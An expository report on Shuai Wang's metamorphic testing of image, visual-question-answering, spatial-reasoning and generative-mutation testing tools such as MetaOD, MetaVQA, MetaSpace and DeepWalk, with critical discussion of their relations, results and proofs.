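# Shuai Wang's metamorphic testing of neural networks for images, sound and text

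## Testing image models when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing is a method for finding errors in software when nobody knows the correct output. A tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should. Between 2019 and 2024, Shuai Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and his co-authors used this method to test neural networks that handle images, sound and text.

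Wang's research covers AI security, software security and data privacy. Tsong Yueh Chen, who specializes in software testing and debugging, invented metamorphic testing and has published more on it than anyone else. Yuanyuan Yuan and Qi Pang studied under Wang in these years and co-wrote later studies with him. Yuan's doctoral thesis is about information leaks from AI infrastructure, and Pang's master's thesis is about testing models that make decisions in sequence.

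### The oracle problem

An ordinary software test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct, such as a table of known answers or a person who checks. Often no oracle exists or using one is impractical, which testers call the oracle problem. It is acute for image models because a person has to label what each photograph shows, and a model in use processes far more photographs than anyone will label.

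The sine function is a simple example of how to test a program without knowing the right answer. Suppose a program computes sin(x) to 100 significant digits and a tester wants to check its output for x = 1.234. The tester has no table with that many digits but knows the identity sin(x) = sin(π − x), and so runs the program again on π − 1.234, or about 1.9076. Both outputs should begin 0.9438 and agree in every later digit, apart from rounding. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, though the comparison does not show which.

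An identity used in this way is a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing*, a 2018 review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, defines the term as a necessary property of the target function over two or more inputs and their outputs. The sine relation has an input change, x₂ = π − x₁, and an output rule, f(x₂) = f(x₁). The tester replaces the ideal function f with the actual program P and checks whether P(x₂) = P(x₁).

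Many relations split this neatly, but some don't. If the shortest route from a to b passes through c, its length must equal the shortest distance from a to c plus the shortest distance from c to b. The tester cannot choose the later inputs until the program has returned a route. Some useful checks are not metamorphic relations, such as checking that a sine lies between −1 and 1, because they involve only one input at a time.

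A violation proves that the program has an error if the relation is sound, meaning true of the ideal function. An unsound relation can lead a tester to report a bug in a correct program. For example, the false identity sin(x) = sin(π/2 − x) fails at x = 0, where a perfect program returns 0 for the left side and 1 for the right. Passing a test based on a sound relation does not prove that a program is correct, because a program that returns 2 sin(x), or 0 for every input, always satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). Testing more relations can expose more faults. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six varied relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could have detected.

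The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report that Chen, Cheung and Yiu published at HKUST in 1998, two decades before Wang's work there. They thought it was wasteful to put aside tests that revealed no error, as testers usually did, because those tests could still be used to build the next ones.

One of their examples is a faulty program that searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25. It correctly returns position 6. But it skips one element too many whenever it moves to the upper part of a list, and searching for either neighbour, 18 or 40, exposes the fault. Another example, closer to what Wang would do with photographs, relies on the fact that swapping two equations in a linear system does not change the solution. A faulty solver in the report correctly solves a system of three equations, so substituting its answer back into them would not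 reveal the fault. When the second and third equations are swapped, however, the solver reports that no solution exists.

Metamorphic testing has since found many real faults, including more than 100 in the C compilers GCC and LLVM. In *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) count it as a mainstream answer to the oracle problem. Soundness is harder to establish for images than for the sine relation, which can be proved, because it depends on a judgement about what an edit does to the scene in a photograph.

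### Pasting objects into photographs

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. In December 2019, Wang and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich posted a method for testing detectors without labeled images, which they presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in 2020. They describe their system, MetaOD, as the first metamorphic testing system for object detectors.

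MetaOD works in three stages: it extracts objects from existing images, selects one, and inserts it into a background photograph. The detector then processes both the original and the composite. MetaOD discards whatever the detector returned for the inserted object and compares the rest. If D(I) stands for the detections on photograph I, and I + o for the same photograph with object o pasted in, the relation is

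D(I + o) without the detections on o = D(I).

Suppose the original image shows two cars and a cyclist, and MetaOD pastes in a dog. The detector should still find the cars and the cyclist, with the same labels, and nothing else except possibly the dog. Missing the cyclist or reporting a pedestrian who isn't there is a violation. Whether the detector finds the dog doesn't affect the result, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether a pasted-in dog should count as a dog.

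The relation is valid only under certain conditions. If the dog covers the cyclist, for example, it is correct for the detector to omit the cyclist. Requiring equal results is also strict for a detector that uses confidence scores. If it reports every object scoring above 0.25, an object whose score slips from 0.26 to 0.24 disappears from the results, which counts as a violation even though the change is trivial.

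Wang and Su ran MetaOD on four commercial detection services and four pretrained models distributed with Google's TensorFlow software, and found tens of thousands of detection failures. This shows that the method can find many errors with little effort, but the total doesn't measure how often the detectors fail in use, because one photograph can supply many composites and the total grows with the number a tester makes.

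They also retrained a model on the composites that had caused errors. Its mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects without false detections, rose from 9.3 to 10.5, a relative gain of about 13% from a very low base. So the model learned something from the composites, but a detector could in principle improve either by coping better with crowded scenes or by learning to ignore pasted edges, and only the first would help much on ordinary photographs.

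A tester has to choose where an object goes and how large to make it. The simplest method is to choose at random, but a tester can also use a guided search for the edits most likely to cause errors. A 2026 experiment offers some evidence of how much guidance helps, although it altered whole images rather than inserting objects. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to look for the smallest mix of rotation, zoom and four other changes that would alter what a model identified in 30 underwater photographs. (Their co-author Shuai Wang, who works at the certification company DNV, is a different person from the subject of this report.) They tested BLIP and CLIP, two models that connect images with text and were already several years old. Guided search was more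 effective than random search overall, but with BLIP random search did better on several of the images.

Yousaf and colleagues' relation needs the same care as MetaOD's. They allow a zoom of up to 1.3, which can push an object at the edge out of the frame, in which case a changed count is correct. To avoid treating tiny fluctuations in CLIP's confidence scores as violations, they count only changes of at least 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

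### Failed recognition, or a reaction to the paste?

Pasting an object into a photograph can introduce visual flaws, such as a hard outline, light from the wrong side, or a size that doesn't fit the scene. If the model then misses a cyclist it detected in the original photograph, the cause may be the new object nearby or one of these flaws.

Wang and Su respond mainly by designing the extraction, selection and insertion steps to produce natural-looking composites. They also offer the retraining result as evidence of practical use. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction*, a short paper from the 2021 software-engineering conference ICSE, still objects that a synthetic image may look unreal to a person, and that a failure on such an image may then reveal little about a detector's ability. The paper proposes rebuilding vehicles from real photographs as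 three-dimensional shapes and placing them in empty space according to the photograph's perspective.

The test is still valid despite the objection, because a detector that misses the cyclist in the composite is wrong, whatever caused the error. But the objection does give a reason to doubt that the detector would make similar errors on real streets, where nothing has a pasted outline.

The later paper *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) concerns generated images with added objects, made as training data for detectors. To find the new objects, it compares detections before and after the edit much as MetaOD does, matching boxes that have the same class and overlap by at least half (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). But it counts a source object without a match as one that the edit failed to preserve, whereas MetaOD would count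 it as a detector error. Both readings can be right in their own setting, because a generative model may repaint parts of the scene around the new object, while plain pasting leaves the pixels outside the pasted region unchanged. A tester who switches from pasting to generation to get more natural images can therefore be less sure that a missing match is the detector's error.

The best evidence on newer detectors comes from Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text prompt describes, where older detectors know a fixed list of classes. The researchers took 179 street photographs, each with one labelled object in the road, and had an image generator paint odd new objects over the originals. After they had removed failed attempts by hand, 3,539 synthetic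 images remained. Their test asks whether the detector finds the painted object itself, which MetaOD ignores, so it bears on the artefact question more than on MetaOD's relation. With the prompt "object on the street" and a lenient confidence threshold of 0.1, their counts give these shares of objects missed:

| Detector | Real objects missed | Painted objects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding DINO | 9% | 26% |
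| MDETR | 10% | 31% |
| OmDet | 30% | 26% |
| YOLO-World | 26% | 49% |
| Faster R-CNN (older type, no prompt) | 79% | 38% |

Three of the four open-vocabulary detectors missed painted objects clearly more often than real ones, which fits the worry about artefacts. OmDet did slightly better on painted objects than on real ones, and the older Faster R-CNN did far better on them, so an artificial look does not always make objects harder to detect. The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. When the prompt was just "object", Grounding DINO missed real objects almost as often as painted ones (14% versus 16%).

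The pattern of misses across scenes is stronger evidence that many of these failures are real weaknesses in recognition. Mütze and colleagues reused each photograph 20 times with different painted objects, then repeated this with other generator settings. Certain scenes produced misses almost every time, while most produced none, and an object's location mattered more than what the object was. If bad seams were the main cause, misses should have depended on the quality of each painted object, not on the photograph around it. The evidence is only partial, because Grounding DINO's average precision with the prompt "object" fell from 55% on real objects to 20% on painted ones, and the researchers themselves suspect a lack of photorealism.

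### Object insertion after MetaOD

Other testers adopted the technique and changed its accompanying rule. *ObjTest*, a tool for testing three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector, removes and replaces objects as well as inserting them.

The fullest adaptation is MetaIC, which Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) presented in *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*. Because a caption is a single sentence about whatever stands out in the image, they could not simply discard the inserted object, so their metamorphic relation requires the caption to change in a specific way. After MetaIC pastes a cow into a picture of a man, the new caption should mention the man and the cow and no other object, with the correct singular or plural for each.

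This is sound only if the man still stands out, so MetaIC controls the size of the cow. If the largest existing object fills less than 40% of the picture, the new object's area is 0.8 to 1.3 times a weighted average of the existing objects' areas. Otherwise, it is 0.1 to 0.37 times that average. MetaIC also makes several versions of each composite with different amounts of overlap, from none up to a set limit, such as 45% of an existing object. Allowing overlap revealed more errors, and more varied ones.

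MetaIC reported 16,825 problems in one Microsoft service and five research models, starting from 1,000 images. Between 84.9% and 98.4% of the reports were genuine errors, depending on the system. Yu and colleagues also applied the method to the training data and found 151 wrong labels in MS COCO Caption, a standard captioning dataset. By then Wang's own group had applied metamorphic testing to models that answer questions about images, though without pasting in objects.

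## Checking whether visual question answering models contradict themselves

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "How many giraffes are there?", and returns a short answer. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perception Matters*, presented MetaVQA, which tests these models by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. Tsong Yueh Chen was one of the authors. (A later benchmark for driving scenes is also called MetaVQA but is unrelated.)

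Contests ranked VQA models by their accuracy on labelled questions, many of which need some reasoning. To answer "Is the microwave occupied?", for example, a model has to find the microwave and tell whether anyone is using it. Yuan and colleagues wanted to test the simpler skills this reasoning depends on, such as recognizing and counting objects. MetaVQA can change the question as well as the photograph, while MetaOD, Wang's earlier system for testing object detectors, could only change the photograph.

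### Turning detected objects into tests

MetaVQA starts by running an object detector on a photograph and builds its questions from what the detector finds. The detector can recognise thousands of kinds of objects and hundreds of properties, such as colours and postures. MetaVQA doesn't treat the detector's output as the correct answer. If the detector mistakes a goat for a dog, the VQA model should still give consistent answers about dogs.

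Suppose a photograph shows one person and two giraffes. MetaVQA asks for the total number of people and giraffes (q), then for the number of people (q₁) and the number of giraffes (q₂). If V(q, i) is the model's answer to question q about image i, the partition relation is

V(q, i) = V(q₁, i) + V(q₂, i).

The first answer should equal the sum of the other two, so 3, 1 and 2 are consistent, but if the model answers 4, 1 and 2, at least one answer is wrong. The answers 2, 1 and 1 would pass even though the model has missed a giraffe. MetaVQA also divides objects by property, such as standing and lying giraffes. Some of its questions include an object that isn't in the photograph, which should add zero to the count.

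Two other relations also change only the question. Reordering changes "people and giraffes" to "giraffes and people", and the answer must stay the same. Reversion pairs "Is there any giraffe?" with "Is there no giraffe?", and the answers must be opposite, so V(q′, i) ≠ V(¬q′, i).

MetaVQA edits photographs from the COCO dataset using the object boxes and outlines that come with them. The method needs no labelled answers, but this part does need labelled objects. Image cutting divides a photograph into vertical strips, cutting only in the gaps between boxes so that it splits no object. The model's counts of an object in the strips should add up to its count for the whole photograph. For "Is there any giraffe?", the answer for the whole photograph should be "yes" if it is "yes" for at least one strip. For "Is there no giraffe?", it should be "yes" only if it is "yes" for every strip.

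MetaVQA can also paste in one more object or hide one under a white patch. If the question is about other objects, the answer should stay the same: V(q, i) = V(q, i′), where i′ is the edited image. A variant called Removal+ hides an object that the question does count, so the relation becomes

V(q, i) = V(q, i′) + 1.

In the example, hiding the person should lower the total from 3 to 2.

### Ten models and 4.9 million violations

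Yuan and colleagues tested ten models, including the 2018, 2019 and 2020 winners of the VQA Challenge. They ran the same 2.4 million checks on each model. The table gives failure rates for the 2020 winner, the larger version of Oscar (which did comparatively well), ViLBERT, and all ten models together.

| Relation | Checks per model | GridFeat+MoViE (2020 winner) | Oscar (large) | ViLBERT | All ten models |
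| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partition | 142,213 | 95.0% | 84.9% | 23.9% | 73.1% |
| Reordering | 142,213 | 24.1% | 23.7% | 8.8% | 27.2% |
| Reversion | 53,221 | 68.8% | 34.9% | 98.7% | 66.4% |
| Cutting | 315,796 | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Insertion | 836,574 | 11.8% | 5.7% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| Removal | 806,872 | 10.8% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Removal+ | 105,847 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.5% |

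The main result was over 4.9 million "erroneous answers", about 20% of some 24 million checks. Each one is a broken relation, not an answer that anyone identified as wrong. Partition and reordering share a question, so one wrong total can break both relations. The 20% also depends on the mix of tests. Insertion and removal make up 68% of the checks and rarely fail, while Removal+ makes up under 5% of the checks but a fifth of the violations. The rates for separate relations are therefore more informative than the overall rate.

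The average failure rate on partition checks was 91.7% across seven of the models, excluding ViLBERT and two versions of VisualBERT. The 2020 winner failed 94.97% of these checks, although its designers had specifically improved its counting. More training data didn't reliably help. Pythia, the 2018 winner, failed 92.0% in its basic version and 97.9% in a version whose training data included the photographs used in the test.

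ViLBERT and the two versions of VisualBERT answer "0" to most counting questions, which is the only reason they seem to do much better on partition, with failure rates of 24% to 35%. In one example from the supplement to Yuan and colleagues' study, VisualBERT answers "0" for cats, for couches, and for both together in either order. It passes because 0 = 0 + 0, much as a program that returns 0 for every input passes the sine test. Answering "0" every time also satisfies reordering and the counting versions of cutting, insertion and removal. It cannot satisfy Removal+, because 0 ≠ 0 + 1, and all three models failed that test more than 99% of the time.

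A habit of answering "2" would have the opposite effect on partition, because 2 ≠ 2 + 2. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) note that "2" was the typical answer to "how many" questions in the main VQA dataset. They also found that several models of the time made little use of the image when the answer was a number. Oscar answered "2" for the total in eight of the twelve partition failures shown in the supplement to the MetaVQA study. In one, it counted five trees and one frisbee but answered "2" for trees and frisbees. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common the habit was.

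Yuan and colleagues broke down Oscar's partition failures by whether the things named in the question were in the photograph. When neither was there, Oscar failed 50% to 58% of the time, depending on whether the question paired objects or properties. The rate was 73% to 75% with one present and 89% to 93% with both. Oscar failed often even in the easiest case, where neither was present and all three answers should have been zero, because it often reported things that the detector had not found.

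### Can a correct model fail these tests?

Partition by property can report a false violation when one person or object has both properties. Yuan and colleagues give "walking" and "reading" as an example pair of actions, but a person can do both at once. If a photograph shows one such person, a correct model could count one person walking or reading, one person walking and one person reading. MetaVQA would report a violation because 1 ≠ 1 + 1. MetaVQA draws its pairs from 48 actions listed in the supplement. Many of these can overlap, such as "standing", "smiling" and "holding", and the list includes both "laying" and "lying". The 13 colours include both "dark" and "black". Neither the study nor its supplement discusses the problem.

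But double counting can't explain most of the failures. When both items were present, Oscar failed at least 89% of the time on object pairs as well as property pairs, and most object pairs, such as horses and trees, don't overlap.

Reversion produces negative questions, and a yes-or-no answer to these can be ambiguous. If someone asks "Is there no giraffe?", the answer "no" can mean "No, there isn't one" or "No, that's wrong, there is one". MetaVQA accepts only the second meaning. Of the twelve reversion failures in the supplement, five are pairs of "no" answers, such as "no" to both "Is there any purple dog?" and "Is there no purple dog?" A person who saw no purple dog might well answer the same way. The other seven are pairs of "yes" answers, which are harder to defend, though "yes" could be short for "yes, there is". Yuan and colleagues count all twelve as errors without discussing the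 ambiguity. A clearer pair of questions would be "Does the image contain a giraffe?" and "Is the image free of giraffes?"

As with MetaOD's composites, a model tested on these edited photographs may be reacting to the edit itself. As precautions, Yuan and colleagues insert only kinds of objects already in the scene, keep the new object's box from overlapping others, and hide an object only if its box is clear of the others. But hiding an object can still leave an odd white rectangle in the middle of a street, and they don't report having people check the edited images. They also found that many insertion failures occurred when the new object was close to an existing one, and suggest that it disturbed how the model divides an image into regions.

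In the ordinary removal test, white patches changed Oscar's answers about other objects in only 3.9% of checks, so the patches did not generally confuse it. Its 91.6% failure rate on Removal+ therefore more likely means that it didn't lower its count by one when a counted object disappeared.

A partition failure proves that a model's answers are inconsistent, but it doesn't show why. Yuan and colleagues treat it as a failure of perception, though the model also has to understand an unusual question and add two numbers. A model could count people and giraffes correctly and still get the total wrong.

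### Human-written sub-questions

Checks of this kind existed before MetaVQA. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), two studies from 2019 generated linked questions automatically, one from structured descriptions of scenes and the other from existing questions and answers.

Labelled sub-questions can also show which answer is wrong, but people have to write and answer them. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, collected 238,000 from trained crowdworkers. For "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", a worker might add "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" and its answer. When models answered the main question correctly, they got the sub-question wrong 28.14% of the time, which suggests that they sometimes reached the right answer for the wrong reason.

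The researchers chose 144 workers from 540 who had passed a first test, and had three workers write sub-questions for each main question. To check the results, they gave other workers the sub-questions and answers without the image. At least two out of three workers could then answer 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% when they had no visual information. The researchers also used the sub-questions in training, with a method that encouraged a model to use the same parts of an image for a main question and its sub-question, and consistency improved by about 5%.

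MetaVQA can produce far more tests per hour of human work, but only for questions that fit its patterns. For example, it can't use addition to check whether a model's answers about a banana's colour and ripeness are consistent.

### Newer models

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text and can write long answers, now do most VQA. In *MetaRA*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested these models by rewording each question while also changing the image. They made small adjustments such as brightness or rotation, edited an object's colour or texture, changed the background or artistic style, or added text. Average failure rates were about 6% to 14%. On questions that involve reading text in images, added text caused the most failures (13.5%) and small adjustments the fewest (7.1%).

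MetaRA counts a failure when the model's answer differs from the labelled one, although Xu and colleagues present it as independent of labelled answers. It is therefore closer to an ordinary robustness test than to MetaVQA. They also ran MetaVQA on several multimodal models and report that both methods rank the models in the same order. This is doubtful because the numbers listed as MetaRA failure rates appear to be accuracies. Most of the models, such as LLaVA-1.5, were also old by 2026.

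*HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026), a benchmark with human-checked answers, provides better evidence on joint counts. Some of its questions have the same form as MetaVQA's totals: "How many A and B together?" The best overall model, the largest Qwen3.5, got 92.9% of simple counts and 78.0% of joint counts right. Kimi K2.6 scored 89.0% and 68.0%. The two kinds of question don't use matched photographs, so the gap may partly reflect harder images. Still, these models are clearly far better at joint counting than a 95% partition failure rate would suggest. Letting Qwen3.5 models reason before answering raised their overall accuracy by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points.

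Newer models can still report objects that aren't there. On questions about absent objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, while the much smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 95.6% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for detailed descriptions makes some advanced models less likely to answer zero. High scores on these questions call for the same caution as the BERT-like models' partition results, because a model that answered "0" to everything would score 100%.

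Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, found contradictions within single responses from two recent models, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They asked each model to list every shape in 50 crowded artificial scenes and state how many there were of each type. In one scene, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly but stated counts that added up to 188. It produced an exact list for 20 scenes but gave wrong counts for 19 of them, while Sonnet 5.5 produced an exact list for 39 scenes and gave wrong counts for all of them.

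Because Shi and colleagues knew what was in each scene, they could tell that the list was right and the counts were wrong. This supports the doubt about partition failures, because it shows that a model can recognize every object and still report the wrong number. Using a program to count the listed items, instead of using the model's counts, reduced the error by 71% to 84%. The full procedure made little difference on photographs with only one type of object, so the problem may be less serious in simpler scenes.

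*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a close modern parallel to Removal+. It has 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on normal images to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. In about 77% of the errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object.

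The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. When a part was missing, such as one of an animal's four legs, they still gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases, compared with 22% to 36% when there were extra parts. In most of these tests, the models' reasoning was switched off. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

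The form of a question still affects how well models answer it, which matters for MetaVQA's reversion test. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports that three open models each failed more than 15% of the questions they had already answered correctly in open-ended form when the same questions became yes/no or multiple choice. A model that fails a yes/no question may therefore still have perceived the image correctly.

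### Left, right, near and far

MetaVQA left out spatial relations, which Selvaraju and colleagues had included, because Yuan and colleagues thought it debatable whether they belong to perception. Five years later, Wang's group tested spatial relations in *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which examines multimodal language models used to control robots and drones. The group took images from simulated household navigation, robot-arm and drone tasks, then asked models about the direction, distance, size and depth of what the images showed.

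Three of its six relations come from logic. If b is east of a and c is north of b, then c should be northeast of a. If b is east of a, then a should be west of b, and the distance should be the same in both directions. A model also shouldn't accept two different directions or distances for the same pair. The other three relations come from geometry. The distance from a to c can't exceed the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. An object twice as far away should look half as tall, within a 10% tolerance. The ratio between two objects' estimated real sizes should stay the same from one image to another, within 5%. A program in the logic language Prolog works out what the answers imply and looks for contradictions.

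The researchers ran 30,300 tests on each of six models and found 90,422 violations, about half of all tests. The models' average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.52, where 1 means no violations. Five people who took a tenth of the tests averaged 0.96. Direction was hardest for the models, with scores below 0.38. On questions that required a change of viewpoint, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its direction score only from 0.11 to 0.15, but asking it to draw a map of the scene first raised it to 0.45.

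In this study, unlike the MetaVQA study, the researchers checked for false alarms by hand. They found nine in a random sample of 1,000 violations, all involving size or depth. The direction rule may be flawed. Someone who walks one step east and ten steps north ends up almost due north of the start, yet the rule requires "northeast". This is correct if "northeast" means anywhere both north and east of the start, but not if it means one of eight equal compass sectors. The high human scores suggest that the difference seldom mattered in these scenes.

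The MetaSpace study tested GPT-5 and five other models, all from 2024 or 2025. *Seeking in Space* (2026) covers later models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and finds a similar difference between questions about distance and questions about direction. The proprietary and larger open models almost never contradicted themselves when comparing two distances. Proprietary models that explored the scene for themselves gave incompatible answers 10% to 37% of the time when a question swapped the viewpoint with the object being faced. The overall contradiction rate for GPT-6.1 Sol and two Claude models fell below 2.5% along an ideal route through the scene, so poor exploration probably caused many of the contradictions.

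Even a sound set of spatial relations misses some errors. Xu and colleagues applied MetaSpace and five existing benchmarks to the same recordings. Together these found 1,080 errors that reviewers judged meaningful, and MetaSpace found 988 of them. In the other 92, the model's answers were consistent but wrong. For example, it might say that a cup was left of a plate and the plate right of the cup, when the cup was on the right.

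## Changing images, sound and text without changing what they show

MetaOD and MetaVQA paste in or hide whole objects. A tester can also change the object itself, for example by making a standing dog lie down, and check that a classifier still labels it "dog". In *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) presented DeepWalk, a tool that makes such changes and applies the same technique to recorded speech and written sentences. They first posted the work in December 2021 as *Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Testing by Traversing Data Manifold*, and *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published it under the new title in 2024.

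### Moving along a manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers. Almost every choice of those numbers produces noise, so pictures of a handwritten "1" make up a tiny part of the possible images. Yuan and colleagues simplify the digit to a straight line described by two numbers, its length and its angle. Changing either number within limits gives another "1". The two numbers work like coordinates on a surface, called a manifold, inside the 784-dimensional space of possible images, and every point on that surface is a "1".

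The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that photographs of one kind of thing also lie on a low-dimensional surface. Nobody can write down a Border Collie's coordinates by hand, so DeepWalk trains a generative model that turns 120 coordinates into a picture. In the surface the model learned for Border Collies, most dogs look left when the first coordinate is below zero. Most stand when the second is below zero and lie down when it is above. To mutate a photograph, DeepWalk changes its coordinates and uses the model to generate the new picture.

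Many earlier tools edit pixels directly and limit how many may change, but this limit is a poor safeguard against changing what an image shows. Rotating and resizing a "1" leaves it a "1", yet can change more pixels than erasing most of the digit, which makes it stop being a "1".

### Validity, diversity and the gaps between classes

Yuan and colleagues measure a set of generated inputs in two ways. Validity, written α, is the share of them that lie on a manifold of real data. Diversity, written β, is the share of the real data's variation that they cover. If P is the distribution of real data, Q is the distribution of generated inputs, and Λ is the region where both occur, then

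Q = αQ_Λ + (1 − α)Q_outside

P = βP_Λ + (1 − β)P_outside.

If 90 of 100 generated pictures look like real photographs of dogs and the other ten are a blur, validity is 0.9. If all 90 show standing dogs, and 60% of real dog photographs do, diversity is at most 0.6.

This definition of validity does not require a changed picture to show the same thing as the original, which a metamorphic test needs. It counts a picture as valid if it lies on any of the manifolds, so a dog picture altered into a convincing cat still qualifies. A classifier that answered "cat" would be right, but the test would wrongly report an error.

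Some earlier tools drew every class from one continuous space of coordinates. If one part of the space produces dogs and another produces cars, any path between them must pass through pictures that are neither. Yuan and colleagues put a number on this problem with a result from Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution and the generator covers all K classes, the bound is

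α ≤ exp(−½(D/2L)² − (D/2L)√(2 ln K)).

D is the smallest distance between the manifolds of two classes, and L limits how fast the picture can change as the coordinates move. If L is large, the generator can switch quickly from dogs to cars, and few coordinates produce pictures in the gap between the two classes.

Yuan and colleagues say this makes validity negligible for a dataset such as ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. But the bound depends heavily on D/2L, which they do not estimate. With 1,000 classes, validity is at most 1.5% if D/2L is 1 and at most 69% if D/2L is 0.1.

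The formula is also stricter than its source supports. Tanielian and colleagues derive it only for the limit in which the number of classes grows without end. Their theorem for a finite number of classes gives

α ≤ ((1 + x²)/x²) exp(−½(D/2L)² − (D/2L)x),

where x is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/K. It assumes that the classes are equally common and take up equal shares of the coordinate space. The table compares the two ceilings when the generator covers every class.

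| D/2L | Classes | Formula used for DeepWalk | Theorem for finite K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 7% | 27% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 80% | no limit |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 69% | 81% |

Both columns are upper limits, so real validity could be far lower. Yuan and colleagues ran two earlier generators on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and got only meaningless blocks of colour. Such generators work well on handwritten digits, though, which have ten classes, as CIFAR-10 does. They may have failed on CIFAR-10 because its classes lie further apart than digits do, or because they were too weak for photographs.

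### What the pruning theorem proves

DeepWalk's main defence is to give the generator a class label, so that it deals with one manifold at a time and K is effectively 1. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, had already made test images this way with a different type of generator. The design is sensible but does not rule out spurious images. Tanielian and colleagues found them in the output of BigGAN, which also takes a class label, especially in varied classes such as "bubble".

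A second defence is to discard pictures from places where a tiny move in the coordinates changes the picture a great deal, since these places are likely to lie in a gap. For a generator G at coordinates z, the sensitivity is

‖J(z)‖² = Σᵢⱼ (∂G(z)ᵢ/∂zⱼ)²,

which adds up the squared rate of change of every pixel with respect to every coordinate.

The pruning theorem gives the validity and diversity of the inputs that remain after a tester removes the most sensitive share τ. If the invalid inputs removed make up a share p of the original set, validity changes from α to (α − τ + p)/(1 − τ), and diversity changes from β to β(α − τ + p)/α. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures are valid. Removing ten at random would, on average, remove one invalid picture and leave validity at 90%. If all ten are invalid, validity rises to 900/990, or 90.9%.

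So pruning must raise validity if the removed pictures are invalid more often than average. Tanielian and colleagues argue that sensitive pictures are invalid more often, and they have tested this claim but have not proved it. In one of their tests, removing the most sensitive fifth of a set of generated digits raised precision, the measured counterpart of validity, from 91.2% to 93.3%, but lowered recall, the counterpart of diversity, from 93.7% to 91.8%.

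In DeepWalk's experiments, pruning removed less than 1% of the inputs, so it could have raised validity by at most about one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that nearly all the inputs were valid. It could also mean that the threshold was lenient, because DeepWalk compares each new picture with the most sensitive of its seeds, the real photographs it starts from. It used 50,000 seeds for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for ImageNet.

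The proofs therefore establish less than the word "provably" in the title suggests. The first result sets an upper bound on the validity of other tools but no lower bound on DeepWalk's, and the second gives a small gain if its premise holds. Most of DeepWalk's validity has to come from its class-conditional generator, and only measurement can show how good that generator is.

### How the search works

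DeepWalk uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Some settings in each layer depend on the class of object, so there is no need to train a separate network for each class. Yuan and colleagues decided against diffusion models, which produce more realistic images, because they expected such models to need billions of training images. A developer with that many images could use them directly to test the model under test.

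A GAN turns coordinates into pictures but not pictures into coordinates. To place a seed photograph on its manifold, DeepWalk starts from random coordinates and adjusts them until the generated picture closely matches the photograph. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a seed and multiply its coordinates by a matrix T, or jump to a random point on a manifold.
2. Draw the picture at the new point and discard it if it is too sensitive.
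3. Run the model under test on the picture, and keep the new point if it increases coverage.
4. Use each point kept to update T.

At first every step is a random jump. The chance of using T instead grows by 0.0005 with each success, up to 0.8. A random jump has no original photograph to compare with, so the expected label can only come from the class the generator was drawing.

T is a running covariance matrix of the successful points. If c_t is the latest one and μ_{t−1} is the average of those before it, the update is

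T_t = ((t − 1)/t) T_{t−1} + ((t − 1)/t²)(μ_{t−1} − c_t)(μ_{t−1} − c_t)ᵀ.

DeepWalk therefore makes larger changes in the directions in which successful points have varied most. For example, if changes of posture keep producing new behaviour in a classifier, DeepWalk will make more of them.

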